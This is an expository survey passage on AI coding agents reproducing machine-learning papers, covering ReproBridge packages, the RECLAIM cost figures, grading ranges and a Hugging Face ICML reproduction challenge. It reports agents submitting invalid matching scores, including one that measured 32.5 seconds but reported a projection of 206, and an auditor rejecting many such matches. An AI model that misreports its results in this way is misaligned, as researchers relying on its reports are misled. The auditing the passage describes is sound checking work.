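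Training can make agents better at replication. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Hughes (2026) trained a fairly small model, Faraday, on replication tasks, using rewards from an automatic judge. Faraday beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on held-out tasks.

### ReproBridge

Anyone who reproduces a paper makes decisions that the paper leaves open, such as which library version to install or how to combine several outputs into one score. If nobody records them, the next person has to work them out again. *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether preserving these decisions makes later reproductions more successful.

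They describe a measured score as

Y = μ + D + ε

Here μ is the average score the intended experiment would give, D is the shift caused by departing from that experiment, and ε is random variation. Averaging many runs removes most of ε but none of D, which ReproBridge is meant to reduce.

Its agents start from a paper and its released code. They write down what each experiment should measure before running it, then get the experiment working, while separate sessions review the plans and records. The resulting package contains the repaired code, a set-up procedure for the software and data, scripts that launch each experiment, and a guide that explains every repair and every choice the paper left open.

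For the test, Wang and colleagues sampled papers that ICML 2026 had highlighted and that had code, and kept 36. Five people, who could use coding agents, each tried to reproduce 1,463 scores from the original code. They confirmed 1,029 of the published scores, and only those went into the test. Another 183 came out different, and missing files, faulty code or limited resources blocked the remaining 251.

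New agent sessions then tried to reproduce these scores with either the original code or the package. They had 24 hours per paper and could not see the human results. A score counted as a match if it fell within

x̄ ± max(3.04s, 1% of x̄)

where x̄ is the average of the five human results and s their standard deviation. The factor 3.04 gives a 95% range for one new run when only five earlier ones are available. An auditing agent also had to find no evidence of a copied or substituted result.

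| Model running the agent | Success with original code | Success with package | Saving in model fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.6% | 90.8% | 16.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 91.6% | 20.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.5% | 93.3% | 23.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.2% | 94.7% | 17.7% |

The package helped every model overall, and the weakest gained the most. The improvement also held when each paper counted equally and when Wang and colleagues narrowed the accepted range. However, each model did worse with the package on three to six of the 36 papers.

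Recording a decision can help agents reproduce a result. A paper on concept models reported a distance between formulas without explaining how to combine four separate distances. An agent working from the original code added them and got 60, while the published value was 15. The next agent used the package, which specified the average, and got 15.

A further experiment on 12 papers tested whether the package was better than an earlier agent's leftover files. Claude Sonnet 5 reproduced 73.9% of the scores with the original code alone, 81.2% when it also had the earlier agent's code, scripts and logs, and 93.0% with the package. Removing any one of the package's four parts lowered the result by 3 to 5 points. This supports the hypothesis, but the package came from a separate run with its own reviews, so some of its 12-point advantage over the leftover files may come from more careful work rather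 than better records.

Building a package cost about $140 per paper in model fees. At the measured savings, recovering this would take 8 to 13 further reproductions of each paper with the Claude models and about 76 with the much cheaper Gemini model. Few papers are reproduced that often, so the higher success rate is the better reason to build a package. Wang and colleagues mainly want authors to build packages before submission, when they can still correct any problems the agents find.

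### Repairs, copying and memory

An AI agent may match a published result only after repairing the original code. In ReproBridge's test, agents with the original code changed it in 113 of 144 sessions, and many of the changes were necessary. One paper's program gave all 10,000 test images the same label, which produced an error score of 8.9 where the paper reported 2.3. With the labels repaired, the score was about 2.3. The published result was reproducible, but not with the released program, and a verdict of "reproduced" alone would leave that out. ReproBridge's guide records such repairs, but it can also pass a wrong choice on to everyone who uses the package, so two agents that start from the same package do not provide independent confirmation.

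Some matching scores don't come from a valid measurement. The auditor rejected 173 of the 869 matching scores that Gemini produced from the original code, compared with 6 of 938 from the packages. In one case an agent measured a time of 32.5 seconds but reported a projection of 206. Two people checked 818 outcomes and found 39 invalid ones, including eight that the auditor had missed.

Whether an agent's reproduction is independent depends partly on its model's training data. If that data included the original code, the model may fill a gap in the paper from memory or repeat the original's mistakes, even when the agent writes its own program. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) describes 12 attempts on four papers, and according to the summary *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, all 158 recorded targets matched. But the four papers date from 2016 to 2023,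 so the training data probably included code for them. Papers without public code, like those in RECLAIM's hardest group, are a better test. Agents that use the same model may also misread a sentence in the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams.

### Matching a score without testing the comparison

Reproducing one score, even faithfully and independently, does not establish that one model is better than another. Wang and colleagues excluded baselines from their test, and RECLAIM checks a single number per paper. ReproBridge's accepted range is also too wide to settle close comparisons. For an AUC of 0.800, it extends at least 0.008 in each direction, which is more than the gap between many competing models.

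These grading rules can also penalize an agent for correcting an error. An agent that repeats the 2015 test of DKT on ASSISTments2009 should get an AUC near the published 0.86 and pass if it leaves the duplicate answers in. If it notices the leak and removes them, its AUC will drop to about 0.75 and it will fail.

Agents can look for such problems when asked to. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an agent compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. It found 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers whose code it could retrieve. Most were missing code or differences between the paper and the program, but some were bugs or serious flaws in method. The agent could find the code behind every result it traced for only 8% of the papers. Eleven researchers checked 120 of the findings and judged 1.7% to be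 wrong. They did not measure how many problems the agent missed.

Nearly all this work uses the original data. An exception is *ReplicatorBench* (2026), in which agents must find new data to test 39 claims from social and behavioural science.

### Lower costs and a conference-wide challenge

In RECLAIM, an attempt cost $12 on average, including GPU time, or $66 for each confirmed success. Agents also save human time. Nadgir and colleagues had five people reproduce results from 20 papers, with and without an agent. Sessions without an agent lasted about twice as long, and five of those 25 reached the three-hour limit, while no session with an agent did. In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, the agent did all the work after a person started it. The experiment did not measure whether the final answers were correct.

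Low costs also make it practical to check many papers at once. In July and August 2026, 1,221 people took part in the Hugging Face challenge to reproduce ICML 2026 with coding agents. Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, reports that in 19 days they produced 6,816 records of attempts on 2,226 papers:

| Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | 51% |
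| Fully reproduced | 266 (12%) |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | 23% |
| Different teams reached conflicting results | 242 (11%) |

The categories overlap, and an automated judge made the first assessment. Participants chose their own papers, so the percentages may not hold for the conference as a whole. The organizers confirmed several real errors, including a flawed theorem and an evaluation distorted by the filler tokens that make texts equally long. But some supposed refutations were wrong, and many other cases stayed unresolved because materials were missing or the tests were too small. Hugging Face offered the first 750 participants only $20 each in GPU credit.

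Computing costs are a greater obstacle to reproducing comparison studies than to reproducing single scores. GPU time made up 78% of the spending in RECLAIM, even though Salunkhe and colleagues chose the cheapest experiment that supported each paper's main claim. Repeating a comparison fairly requires running every model with several seeds and searching again for the baseline's settings. An agent can set up this work much more cheaply than a person can, but the computation is still necessary.
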